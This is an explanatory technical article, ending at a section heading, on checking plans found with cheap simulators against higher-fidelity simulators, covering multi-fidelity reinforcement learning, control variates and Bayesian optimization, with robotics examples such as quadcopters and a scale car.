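# Checking candidate plans against higher-fidelity simulators before real-world trials

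## Why plans found in a cheap model are checked before a real trial

Checking candidate plans in better simulators is common in robotics, engineering design, drug discovery and machine learning. A computer first searches through many possible plans and scores each one with a fast, rough simulation. The plans with the best scores go on to a slower, more accurate simulation or a physical mockup, and only those that still score well are tried in the real world. Engineers and researchers do this because real trials take time and money and sometimes destroy hardware or kill people, and because the plan that looks best in a rough simulation often performs worse than predicted in reality.

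A *plan* is whatever the designer chooses, such as the shape of a wing, a molecule, a sequence of commands, or a policy (a rule for what a robot does in each situation). The *cheap model* is the fast, less accurate model used to search for plans. The *expensive model* is the slower, more accurate simulation or mockup used to check the plans the search finds. *Promotion* means sending a plan from one model to the next, more accurate one. The chain ends in a *real trial*, which is the first execution of the plan in the world or an experiment that stands in for it. *Fidelity* is how closely a model's scores match reality, and a *discrepancy* is the difference between two models' scores for the same plan, or between a model's score and reality.

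A model is "cheap" or "expensive" only relative to other models. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one that estimates the output as accurately as the task requires, and a low-fidelity model as one that estimates the same output less accurately. The same program can therefore be high-fidelity for one task and low-fidelity for another. In turbulence research, a simulation that averages the flow over time is the lowest-fidelity option, below simulations that resolve the eddies. In aerodynamic design, it is often the highest-fidelity option, above simpler equations that ignore friction in the air. A cheap model may also be a *surrogate*, a fast statistical or learned model fitted to the outputs of another model.

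### How search finds a model's errors

An *exploit* is a plan whose high score comes from an error in the model. Exploits can turn up even when nobody is looking for them, because each score is the plan's real value plus some error. Ranking plans by score therefore brings up overrated plans along with good ones, and a longer search is more likely to find a plan whose score has a large error.

A simulator's ranking can be misleading even when its errors are rare. Suppose one scores 10,000 plans whose real values lie between 0 and 5. It scores all but ten correctly and overrates those ten by 6 points each, so its average error is 0.006 points. An engineer who compares ten randomly chosen plans with reality has about a 99 percent chance of finding no error. Yet the ten overrated plans all score 6 or more, so they fill the first ten places in the ranking.

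Researchers who use evolutionary search, which breeds new plans from the best-scoring old ones, have many times found plans that scored well by exploiting flaws in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts. In one, a researcher wanted a controller that would gently brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately produced near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The winning controllers applied a force too large for the program to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which the program counted as no stress on the plane or pilot. In another, simulated swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, because the simulator's rounding of rapid motion added energy that pushed them through the water.

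People do repair simulators, but a repair removes only the error that somebody has noticed. Lehman and colleagues also describe physicists who searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got a solution with all the atoms at one point. They changed their energy model to forbid this, but the next search returned low energies that broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up the collaboration.

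There is also a mathematical reason to expect that some error will always remain to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares two models of how an environment responds to actions, one of which may be reality itself. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under each. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π),

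that is, if the two models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that when the policies may change their behaviour from one time step to the next, only two kinds of model pair escape: those that rank every policy identically, and those in which one model gives every policy the same value. A similar result holds for large sets of policies that do not change over time. The theorem establishes that a reversal exists. It does not establish that the reversal is large or that a search will land on it, and under a looser definition of exploitation the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to be safe. But the result applies to any imperfect model, which includes the expensive one.

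Choosing a plan depends more on the order of the scores than on their size. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model that predicts what a robot's cameras would see gave success rates below the real ones but still ranked eight variants of a robot policy accurately. An error that lowers all scores equally does not change which plan scores highest. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that such agreement depends on which policies the testers try, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that enters new states or exploits a modelling artifact. Search can produce controllers that do either.

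### Errors that one model makes and errors that both make

Two models can be wrong about a plan separately or together, and the value of a second opinion depends on which it is. Write T for the plan's real value. Then

cheap score = T + S + A

expensive score = T + S + B

where S is the *shared error*, the part that is wrong in the same way in both models, and A and B are the *level-specific errors*, which occur in the cheap model only and in the expensive model only.

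In an invented example, a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has to cross a furnished room. A plan is a flight path, and it scores higher for a quick crossing without damage. In plan P, the drone flies down the open middle of the room at a moderate speed. In plan Q, it flies straight at a thin table leg. The cheap model computes the drone's position only every tenth of a second, so the drone is in front of the leg at one step and behind it at the next, and the program registers no collision. In plan R, the drone takes a short cut through a narrow gap under a shelf. Both the cheap model and the higher-fidelity simulator treat the air in the gap as still, but in a real room the air pushed down by the rotors would bounce back from the surfaces and throw the drone against the shelf.

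| Plan | T | S | A | B | Cheap score | Expensive score | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Q has the highest score in the low-fidelity model. The higher-fidelity model uses finer time steps, so it detects the crash and lowers Q's score to 1. The check has correctly ruled out Q, but R now has the highest score, 7, and goes to the real trial ahead of P, the best plan. The drone's real result is 1, the same as it would have been without the check.

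*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) reports a well-measured case like plan Q. The researchers evolved gaits for a small four-legged robot whose controller had only two adjustable numbers. Over ten runs, the best gaits in simulation covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. The simulator modeled slipping feet poorly, and fast, unstable gaits magnified small inaccuracies. With so few parameters, the researchers could map the whole space of gaits, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important one. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot. These gaits correspond to plan P, but a search that used only the simulated score had no basis for choosing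 them over gaits that failed on the robot.

Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) describe an example of plan R in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies to steer a wheeled robot around a building in a simulator of the robot's motion, then tested them in a more elaborate simulator that also ran the robot's full control software. After they put a barricade in the way, the system learned a new route, which succeeded in five consecutive runs in the elaborate simulator. On the real ground, the robot never managed to turn to the heading that one stretch of the route required. Neary and colleagues thought the likely cause was errors in the simulated dynamics when the robot turned on loose gravel. The elaborate simulator was built on top of the simple one and kept its physics, adding only noisy position estimates and delays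 between software components. If the gravel was the cause, both simulators had the same error.

### The usual stages and what they cost

A typical pipeline searches for plans, re-scores them, tests them in a mockup and then runs a limited real trial. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for real quadcopters, with prices low enough to show that money is not the only reason for this order.

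The search runs in a simulator that computes roughly 13,000 to 24,000 steps a second on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Training a policy for hovering, landing, following a path or racing takes about 750 to 6,600 seconds, depending on the task and the learning method. The quickest runs use ten million steps, which would take almost four days of uninterrupted flight at the real drone's rate of 30 commands a second.

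The trained policy then flies unchanged in AirSim, a second simulator with its own physics and graphics, to expose behaviour that depends on the peculiarities of the first. The resources needed for re-scoring vary widely. The elaborate simulator of Neary and colleagues cannot run faster than real time, so it is too slow for training. In *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026), the plans are genetic circuits, networks of genes that perform logical operations in a cell. Evaluating a circuit's quality across single cells uses as much of the budget as 67.4 evaluations in the low-fidelity model, while evaluating its burden on the cell's growth uses only as much as 2.2. These demands also explain why designers do not search directly in the higher-fidelity model. In one of Flynn's comparisons, the whole budget allowed about 32 single-cell evaluations, and neither search method improved on its starting point.

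The mockup in *E2E-Fly* is a real drone in an empty room. Cameras track its position, and the simulator sends it 30 images a second of virtual obstacles. The motors, air and delays are real, but hitting a virtual wall does no damage. Sun and colleagues use a drone that costs about $280 and keep the main computer on the ground, where a crash can't damage it. However, the images come from the simulator in which the policy was trained, so the mockup repeats any errors in how that simulator renders a scene.

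The last stage is free flight on a drone that costs about $630 and carries its own camera and computer. A crash can destroy the drone and its sensors, so the control software returns it to a stable hover when the software detects a hazard or the operator intervenes. Most such work includes few real trials. Neary and colleagues tested each trained policy 100 times in the simple simulator, but show five runs of the assembled system in the elaborate simulator and four on the robot.

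### Filtering plans, guiding the search and correcting the cheap model

The pipeline described so far uses the better model as a filter. After the search finishes, the better model re-scores the best plans, and those that score badly are dropped. This is simple and can work very well. Flynn measured how much quality a designer loses by choosing the design that the lower-fidelity model ranks highest, on a scale where 0 is the best available circuit and 1 the worst. The average loss over 72 test cases was 0.369, although part of it arose because the better models measured different properties of the circuit rather than the same property more accurately. In a further comparison under fixed budgets, using 34 percent of the budget to re-score the top designs cut the average excess loss from 0.305 to 0.016. Flynn chose that percentage using the same cases on which it was tested, so the result probably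 overstates the benefit somewhat. The comparison also measures success by the higher-fidelity model's scores, and Flynn warns that greater fidelity does not establish ground truth.

Tests in a better model or in reality can also guide the search while it is still running. Mouret and colleagues did this with their walking robot, with a limit of about ten real trials. Every 20 generations, they ran one simulated gait on the robot, choosing the one most unlike the others, and measured how far its real path departed from the simulated path. They used a simple formula to predict from these measurements how far the simulation could be trusted for every other gait. The search then looked for gaits that scored well on both distance and trustworthiness. The gaits it found performed about equally in simulation and on the robot, and went farther in reality than those from any of the alternatives tested,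 including searching directly on the robot. They fell short of the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 mm, because the method gave up some performance to favor gaits the simulator was likely to predict accurately.

Engineers *correct* the cheap model by scoring some plans in both models, fitting a curve to the differences and adding it to every score from the cheap model. In a version for design problems described by Peherstorfer and colleagues, the correction makes the cheap model match the higher-fidelity one in both value and slope at the current design. The search then looks for a better design within a limited distance and accepts it only if it also scores better in the higher-fidelity model. That distance shrinks if the improvement is much smaller than the cheap model predicted and grows if the prediction holds up. Other methods merge the scores of both models into one estimate.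 *Review of multi-fidelity models* (2016) found that about two thirds of the 157 papers it covered built a combined surrogate of this kind, while the rest kept the models separate and moved between them by some rule. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes methods that pool or correct data from the cheap model, and so inherit some of its bias, from those that use the data only to reduce the noise in estimates from the better source.

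When the higher-fidelity source is another simulation, all these uses depend on the difference between the two models, A − B. For plan R that difference is zero, so there is nothing to filter out, steer away from or correct. Peherstorfer and colleagues concede that almost all the methods in their survey treat the higher-fidelity model as the truth, although it only approximates reality. The guarantees for such methods concern convergence to that model's optimum, which is R in the quadcopter's room.

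## Reinforcement learning over a chain of simulators

In reinforcement learning, the plan is a policy. At each step the learning program receives the current *state*, such as a car's speed and position, chooses an *action*, such as a new speed, and gets a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went. The aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward. Usually a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for a little less.

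Many algorithms estimate *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward that follows if the learner takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over possible next states s′. If the Q-values are correct, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

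Learning accurate Q-values takes many trials, including trials of bad actions, which may crash a real robot. A simulator can supply most of the trials, but its errors enter the Q-values, and a policy that always takes the highest value favours actions whose values are overestimated. A filter at the end of the search catches some of these errors. Another approach is to switch between models during learning. Cutler, Walsh and How (2014) introduced an algorithm that does this in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, with explicit rules for when to leave a simulator and when to return to it.

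### Moving up and down the chain

The algorithm arranges the models in a chain, from the simulator that takes the least compute at the bottom to the target task at the top. At each level, the learner estimates the rewards and the *dynamics*, meaning which state follows from each action. An action in a given state counts as unknown until the learner has tried it there a set number of times. The learner assigns unknown actions an optimistic value, which makes it more likely to try them.

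1. Learning starts in the cheapest simulator, where every unknown action has the highest value that the reward scale allows. The learner always takes the action with the highest current value and updates its estimates from the result.
2. After a long enough run of steps with no unknown actions, the learner has very probably found the best policy for that simulator, and it moves up a level.
3. The Q-values go up with it as upper bounds. At the new level, an unknown action starts with its value from the level below plus a small margin β. The learner tries the action only if nothing better turns up.
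4. The rewards and dynamics that the learner measures at the higher level replace the estimates at the levels below.
5. If the learner is about to take an action that is still unknown one level down, and the current level has already taught it something new, it goes back down. There it searches again, using the corrected dynamics.

The last step is called *backtracking*. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a car whose best settings in simulation involve tight turns, which make the real car spin out. The learner uses the spin to correct the simulator's estimates, then looks for the next-best settings in simulation, where trials take fewer resources. The correction covers only situations the real car has encountered, so each exploit still requires some real driving before the learner drops it.

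A *bandit* problem shows the savings most clearly. It has only one state, and each action, called an arm, pays a noisy reward, so an arm is a complete plan. Cutler and colleagues used five arms and three levels, with these average rewards:

| Level | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest simulator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Middle simulator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
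| Top level, first version | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Top level, harder version | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The learner treats an arm as known after 20 samples. It tries all five arms in the lowest-fidelity simulator, which takes 100 samples. Arm 5 does so badly that the learner never tries it again, so the middle simulator takes 80 samples for the other four arms. Only two arms are then worth trying at the top level, which takes 40 samples instead of the 100 needed without simulators.

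In the harder version, the two arms that look best in both simulators turn out to be poor, so backtracking now matters. The full algorithm used 80 samples in the middle simulator and 60 at the top. A method that passes values up but never goes back down used 60 in the middle and 80 at the top. Backtracking therefore moved 20 samples from the top level, where each sample takes the most resources, to the middle level.

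The gain was larger in a task with many states. The learner had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding a puddle that carried a heavy penalty. The lowest-fidelity simulator had no puddle. The middle one had a puddle with a gap in it, and its best route went through that gap, which was a deep part of the puddle at the top level. The one-way method took almost as long as learning without simulators, because it had to explore nearly the whole puddle at the top level. With backtracking, the learner needed fewer than half as many top-level samples, averaged over 1,000 runs, although it did poorly at first because it followed the false short cut.

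### Why the cheap model must be optimistic

All of this depends on one condition. For every state and action, and for each neighbouring pair of levels,

Q_higher(s, a) − Q_lower(s, a) ≤ β.

No level may undervalue an action by more than β compared with the level above it. Cutler and colleagues call a series of simulators that meets this condition an *optimistic multi-fidelity simulator chain*. They define the lower level's fidelity as the negative of the largest gap between its Q-values and those of the level above, or as minus infinity if it breaks the condition anywhere.

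The condition treats overestimates and underestimates very differently. When a simulator overrates an action, the learner tries it at the next level, discovers the error, and has wasted only those trials. When a simulator underrates an action by too much, the learner may never try it again. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that the best arm pays 0.9 at the top level but only 0.3 in the simulator below. Another arm pays 0.6 at both levels. The learner carries the best arm up with an upper bound of 0.4 (0.3 + β), measures the other arm at 0.6, above that bound, and stops. Backtracking can't help, because it starts from surprising results at the top level, where the learner never tries the best arm.

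A larger β would keep the learner from skipping the arm, but it would also raise the bounds of all the other arms. With β at 0.6, the arm's bound would be 0.9 and the learner would try it. However, even after measuring the best arm at 0.9, the learner could skip only those arms that the simulator rates below 0.3. Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), in *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, object that the method needs β in advance, although the gap between the two sets of values is generally unknown.

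Cutler and colleagues argue that the condition is fairly common because simple simulators tend to leave out the things that go wrong. Their simplest car simulator assumes that the car follows any commanded path perfectly, so it makes aggressive driving look better than it is. The argument is weaker for simulators that leave out something useful. A simulator that treated every skid as a crash would undervalue a controlled slide, which might be the fastest way round some tracks.

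If the chain is optimistic, the algorithm guarantees in the bandit case that, with high probability, every action the learner tries at the top level is either close to the best or one that only the top level could have ruled out. The guarantee is weaker with many states, because the proof limits how many unknown situations the learner will enter at the top level but does not show that it had to enter each of them.

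### A real car at the top

Cutler and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a 1/16-scale radio-controlled car, which drove laps of an indoor track while cameras measured its position. The chain had three levels: a simulator in which the car followed its path perfectly, a second that modelled wheel slip, and the car itself. The researchers had fitted the second simulator to test data from the car, but it became less accurate above about 2 metres per second and when the wheels slipped a lot.

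In the first experiment, the learner chose a turning radius, a speed for the straights and a speed for the curves before each three-lap run. Each had five options, which made 125 possible settings. The speeds ranged from 2 to 3.5 metres per second, and nearly all of them were in the range where the better simulator was least reliable. Determining the value of a setting took two runs on the real car, so trying every setting would have taken 250 runs. The one-way method and the full algorithm both found an optimal setting within 60 runs, with laps of about 3.7 seconds. The full algorithm used fewer than half as many real runs as the one-way method.

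In the second experiment, the learner chose a new radius and speed for each segment of the track based on the car's current state. The full algorithm reached the same lap time as one-way transfer with 35 percent fewer real-world samples. It found a fairly complicated policy, in which the car entered the curves wide, then turned sharply towards the straight. The learner had already ruled out policies that were too slow in the lowest-fidelity simulator and those that took the curves too fast in the second. Each figure is an average of only three learning runs, so the percentages are rough.

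These results apply to reality because the top level was the real car, but the proofs also allow a simulator at the top of the chain. In that case, the algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal in that simulator. With the quadcopter's plan R, the short cut under the shelf, no surprise would occur in the higher-fidelity simulator, so the algorithm would not backtrack. The optimistic-chain condition would not reveal the problem either, because for a complete plan it requires only that A − B ≥ −β, and the shared error does not appear in it.

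### Other rules for choosing a simulator

The 2014 algorithm learns about each state and action separately, which is wasteful for a robot because neighbouring positions and speeds usually have similar effects. Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar (2017), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the separate estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at any point and gives a variance as a measure of its uncertainty. The learner moves down a level if the variance for the current action is too high at that lower level, and moves up if the sum of the variances over the last few steps is low enough. One version of the algorithm learns the dynamics and computes a policy from them, and the other learns the Q-values directly.

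The first version learned to steer a simulated quadrotor past walls, with a simple grid as the lowest level and Gazebo, a physics simulator, as the highest. It needed fewer Gazebo samples than the 2014 algorithm. When Suryan and colleagues made the grid less accurate by adding noise, the learner used more Gazebo samples, both in total and as a share of all samples. The second version used a real wheeled robot as the highest level. Its rewards rose faster than those of robots that learned without a simulator or with one-way transfer, although the comparison averages only two trials. The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, which limits the method to fairly small problems. The variance of the Gaussian process also measures only uncertainty about a given simulator's behavior, so after enough samples it will be low even where that simulator is consistently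 wrong.

A chain also assumes that the models have a clear order. Agrawal and McComb (2024), in *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment*, point out that engineering models often have no such order because each is accurate in a different region. A model calibrated for smooth flow can fail on shapes that cause turbulence, and a surrogate is better where it has more data. Their method trains a separate policy on each model. For a given design, it compares the change recommended by each cheap model's policy with the change recommended by the high-fidelity policy, and it mostly uses a cheap model if the two changes are in similar directions. The required similarity rises during training, so the method mostly uses the high-fidelity model by the end. In tests on a mathematical function and on the design of an eight-rotor aircraft,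 the method found more direct paths to good designs than a fixed order of models did. But it relies on the cheap model most where the two policies agree, and they will also agree where both models have the same error.

*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) describes an algorithm that chooses simulators by the information they are expected to provide per unit of cost. It starts with a fixed set of records from the real environment and trains several policies, each on a different random selection of about half the records. It then tracks the probability that each policy is the best. Before each round, it estimates how much a batch of data from each simulator would reduce uncertainty about which policy is best, and divides this *information gain* by the simulator's cost. It runs the simulator with the highest ratio unless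 that ratio is below a threshold, in which case it runs the most accurate simulator. The threshold rises as the budget runs down, which favours the most accurate simulator towards the end.

Sifaou and Simeone tested their method on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running robot, using lower-fidelity versions with 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times the original gravity. At every budget, the method did better than using only the lowest-fidelity simulator, using only the highest-fidelity one, or dividing the budget evenly across levels, though even division came close when the budget was large. They also prove that the average loss per unit of budget shrinks towards zero as the budget grows. However, the learner in their problem has no access to the real environment, and the proof assumes that the highest-fidelity simulator is identical to it, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where that simulator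 is wrong. The proof also assumes that extra data from lower-fidelity simulators never make the final policy worse.

### Using the cheap simulator only to reduce noise

All the methods so far let the low-fidelity simulator influence which actions the learner tries. Khairy and Balaprakash proposed a method that estimates each Q-value from high-fidelity runs and uses low-fidelity runs only to reduce the random noise in that estimate. The results from the two simulators must be correlated, but their values need not be close.

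The technique is a *control variate*, a tool from statistics. Suppose four runs of a policy in the high-fidelity simulator give an average total reward of 34. With so few runs, luck may have had a large effect. The experimenter repeats the four runs in the low-fidelity simulator, with the same starting states and random choices, and gets an average of 58. Thousands of other runs of the policy in that simulator, which needs less compute, average 50. Luck therefore added about 8 points to the four low-fidelity runs. If it added about as much in the high-fidelity simulator, a better estimate there is 34 − 8 = 26. The low-fidelity simulator greatly overestimates this policy's reward, but the error cancels out when 50 is subtracted from 58.

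In general the estimate is

Z = X_high + c (X_low − μ_low),

where X_high and X_low are the results of a matched pair of runs, μ_low is the cheap model's long-run average, and c is a number that sets the size of the correction (−1 in the example). The term in brackets averages zero however wrong the cheap model is. The average of Z is therefore the same as the average of X_high, which is what statisticians mean by an *unbiased* estimate. With the best choice of c, the variance is

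Var(Z) = (1 − ρ²) Var(X_high),

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 percent of the variance, about as good as having five times as many expensive runs. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75 percent. The sign makes no difference, since ρ is squared.

The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the expensive model. In the notation used earlier, its average is T + S + B, which no longer includes the cheap model's own error, A, but still includes the shared error, S, and the expensive model's own error, B.

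Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, applied the idea to *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of using Q-values to choose actions. Such a method runs the policy, estimates which small change in its parameters would raise the reward fastest, makes that change and repeats. With few runs, the estimate is very noisy. Liu and colleagues corrected it with paired runs that shared a starting state and the random numbers that turn the policy's probabilities into actions. The low-fidelity simulator must therefore be able to start from any chosen state, and they left out one standard test robot because they could not reliably reset its contact forces. They proved that the method converges to a policy that no small change would noticeably improve in the high-fidelity simulator, and that the noise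 term in the bound on its progress shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ².

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots in 15 settings. The ordinary simulation was the low-fidelity model, and a copy with altered gravity or friction stood in for the high-fidelity one. Each update used only 100 steps of high-fidelity data and up to 100 times as many low-fidelity steps. For the hopping robot and the two-legged walking robot, the method significantly improved on training with high-fidelity data alone in all eight settings where gravity or friction was between half and twice the normal value. At five times the normal value, the correlation almost vanished, and so did the benefit. For Half-Cheetah, where the low-fidelity data tended to be misleading, the method made little difference at the milder settings, while training on low-fidelity data alone significantly hurt performance. At five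 times the friction, the method's final performance also fell, and they suspect the cause was noise in the estimate of c.

When the low-fidelity data were good, this caution sometimes led to lower rewards than learning from those data more directly. But the more direct methods also failed more often. In five of the 15 settings, training on low-fidelity data alone gave a typical final reward less than half that of training on high-fidelity data alone, compared with one setting for the control variate.

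In one test, Liu and colleagues reversed the sign of the cheap model's reward, so the hopping robot lost points for everything that should have earned them. A policy trained only in the cheap model learned to end each run as fast as possible. The control-variate method still did much better than training on the expensive data alone, because the two models' results were strongly, though negatively, correlated. The 2014 algorithm would have failed here because the reversed rewards undervalue every good action, which severely violates the optimistic-chain condition.

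### From small simulations to a robot arm

The 2025 experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm from 1992. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, extends the method to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training robots in large parallel simulations. Switching to PPO without safeguards failed in the researchers' tests, increasing the variance in most updates, sometimes more than a thousandfold. Paired runs drift apart over time because the two models have different dynamics, and a value of c fitted to a few weakly related pairs can add more noise than it removes.

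The new version frequently restarts the low-fidelity runs from states recorded in the high-fidelity simulator to keep the paired runs close together. It applies the correction only if the correlation is distinguishable from zero and the correction lowers the variance in the available data. Otherwise, it sets c to zero and learns from the high-fidelity data alone.

The restarts weaken the claim that the estimate is unbiased. The paired low-fidelity runs now start from states that occurred in the high-fidelity simulator, while the many unpaired runs that supply μ_low follow the low-fidelity simulator's own trajectories. If the two groups have different averages, the term in brackets no longer averages zero. The researchers acknowledge this and show that restarting the unpaired runs in the same way would remove the bias but leave some noise that could not be reduced. They chose to accept the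 possible bias instead.

The experiments compared the methods on a simulated humanoid and a simulated four-legged robot, each on flat and on rough ground. The low-fidelity simulator used simpler collision shapes and longer time steps. The new method beat PPO trained on the same amount of high-fidelity data in 14 of 16 settings, and in the other two the difference was too small to tell which was better. On the hardest task, the humanoid on rough ground, it did at least as well as PPO trained on 16 times as much high-fidelity data, for each of the three smallest amounts tested. On the four-legged robot, where policies trained in the low-fidelity simulator transferred well, methods that relied more on low-fidelity data gained more.

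A second variant also decides how many cheap runs to buy. If an expensive run costs w times as much as a cheap one, the best number of cheap runs per expensive run is

√( w · ρ² / (1 − ρ²) ),

as long as this is more than 1. With w = 10 and a correlation of 0.9, the answer is about 6.5. With a correlation of 0.3 it falls just below 1, and the algorithm goes back to using only expensive data for its updates. The formula assumes that paired and unpaired cheap runs have the same statistics, which the restarts do not ensure, but this variant improved on plain PPO in all 16 settings.

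The last experiment put a real robot arm at the top level. The arm had to pick up a cube using a camera that lost sight of it in about 69 percent of the steps during contact, whereas the simulator always supplied the cube's exact position. Training started from a policy that succeeded almost every time in simulation and 40 percent of the time on the real arm. After 80 updates with four real attempts each, the control-variate method reached 91.7 percent success on the real arm, while PPO with the same number of real attempts but no simulator data reached 55 percent. Each figure comes from 60 test attempts spread over three training runs. The worst run with the control-variate method (90 percent) beat the best run without it (70 percent).

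The policy often grasped the cube earlier in simulation than in reality, so the paired results had a correlation of only about 0.17 when compared step by step, enough to remove about 3 percent of the variance. The researchers instead used totals over whole attempts, which had a correlation of about 0.6, enough to remove 36 percent.

As the policy improved on the real arm, its success rate in the simulator fell. A check comparing the first and last policies in that simulator would probably have selected the first, even though it succeeded less than half as often as the last on the real arm.

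## Bayesian optimization with models of different cost

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding a good plan when each trial is so slow or expensive that only a few dozen are possible. Robot learning algorithms run their simulators for thousands or millions of steps and learn from each one, whereas an engineer whose simulation runs overnight, or a chemist who must make and measure a material, gets one number per trial. Their plan is usually a design described by a short list of numbers, such as a temperature, a pressure and a mixing ratio.

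Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) describe the basic loop in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*. A program fits a surrogate to the results so far, uses it to rate how worthwhile a trial of each possible design would be, runs the highest-rated trial, adds the result to the data and repeats. The *acquisition function* is the rule that produces the ratings.

### Predicting scores and choosing the next trial

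The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. It starts from a large family of possible curves relating designs to scores, and assumes that similar designs tend to have similar scores. A common formula for the correlation between the scores of two designs is

correlation = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the designs and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the similarity fades. After each trial, curves that fit the measured results become more probable and the others less so. The remaining spread gives every untested design a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested designs and large far from them.

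A program that always tried the design with the highest μ could settle on a mediocre region and never look elsewhere, so acquisition functions also give credit for uncertainty. One simple rule, the *upper confidence bound*, picks the design with the highest μ + kσ, where k sets how much the uncertainty counts. Another, *expected improvement*, is the average amount by which a design would beat the best score so far, counting any worse result as zero:

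EI = (μ − best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − best)/σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (Wang, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extends both rules to problems with constraints and uses them to design a fusion experiment and a joint that carries a high electric current.

### Adding a cheap model

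The standard way to include a cheap model comes from a paper that Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2000. Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, sets it out for any number of levels. With two, it is

expensive(x) = ρ · cheap(x) + δ(x).

The factor ρ rescales the low-fidelity model's scores, and δ(x) is a correction that varies from design to design. The low-fidelity score and the correction each have their own Gaussian process. Engineers often call Gaussian process regression *kriging*, so this version is called *autoregressive co-kriging*. It assumes that once a design's low-fidelity score is known, the low-fidelity scores of other designs add no information about that design's high-fidelity score. Le Gratiet showed that fitting the levels one after another gives the same predictions as fitting them all at once, with less computation.

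The uncertainty of a prediction has two parts:

σ²_expensive(x) = ρ² σ²_cheap(x) + σ²_δ(x).

Cheap runs reduce only the first part. To reduce the second, the program has to run the expensive model at or near x.

Suppose an engineer is choosing the blade angle of a propeller and has already used the low-fidelity model, which has no random noise, to score three angles. The engineer assumes that ρ is 0.8 and expects corrections to average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 and a length scale of 3 degrees. In the table, ± marks one standard deviation.

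| Angle | Cheap score | Prediction before the expensive run | Prediction after it | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22° | 10 | 8.0 ± 2.0 | 5.6 ± 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 24° | 11 | 8.8 ± 2.0 | 5.8 (measured) | 0 |
| 32° | 9 | 7.2 ± 2.0 | 7.1 ± 2.0 | 1.6 |

The angle of 24 degrees has the highest prediction, so the engineer runs it in the high-fidelity model, which gives 5.8. The correction is 5.8 − 8.8 = −3. The correction at 22 degrees, only 2 degrees away, has a correlation of exp(−4/18), or 0.80, with this one. Its expected value is therefore 0.80 × −3 = −2.4, which lowers the prediction at 22 degrees from 8.0 to 5.6. Its standard deviation falls to 2 × √(1 − 0.80²) = 1.2. At 32 degrees the correlation is only 0.03, so the prediction hardly changes. That angle had the lowest score in the low-fidelity model but now has the highest prediction, so the engineer runs it next in the high-fidelity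 model.

This works well if the low-fidelity model's error changes gradually from one design to the next, but an exploit can be limited to a very small range of designs. In the quadcopter's room, the simulator might have registered the crash on a path slightly different from the one through the table leg. If 24 degrees were such a narrow exploit, the high-fidelity run would have lowered the prediction for 22 degrees without good reason. If the engineer had run 22 degrees first and measured the predicted 8.0, the surrogate would have kept its prediction of 8.8 for the exploit at 24 degrees and reduced the uncertainty from 2.0 to 1.2.

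### Choosing the design and the model together

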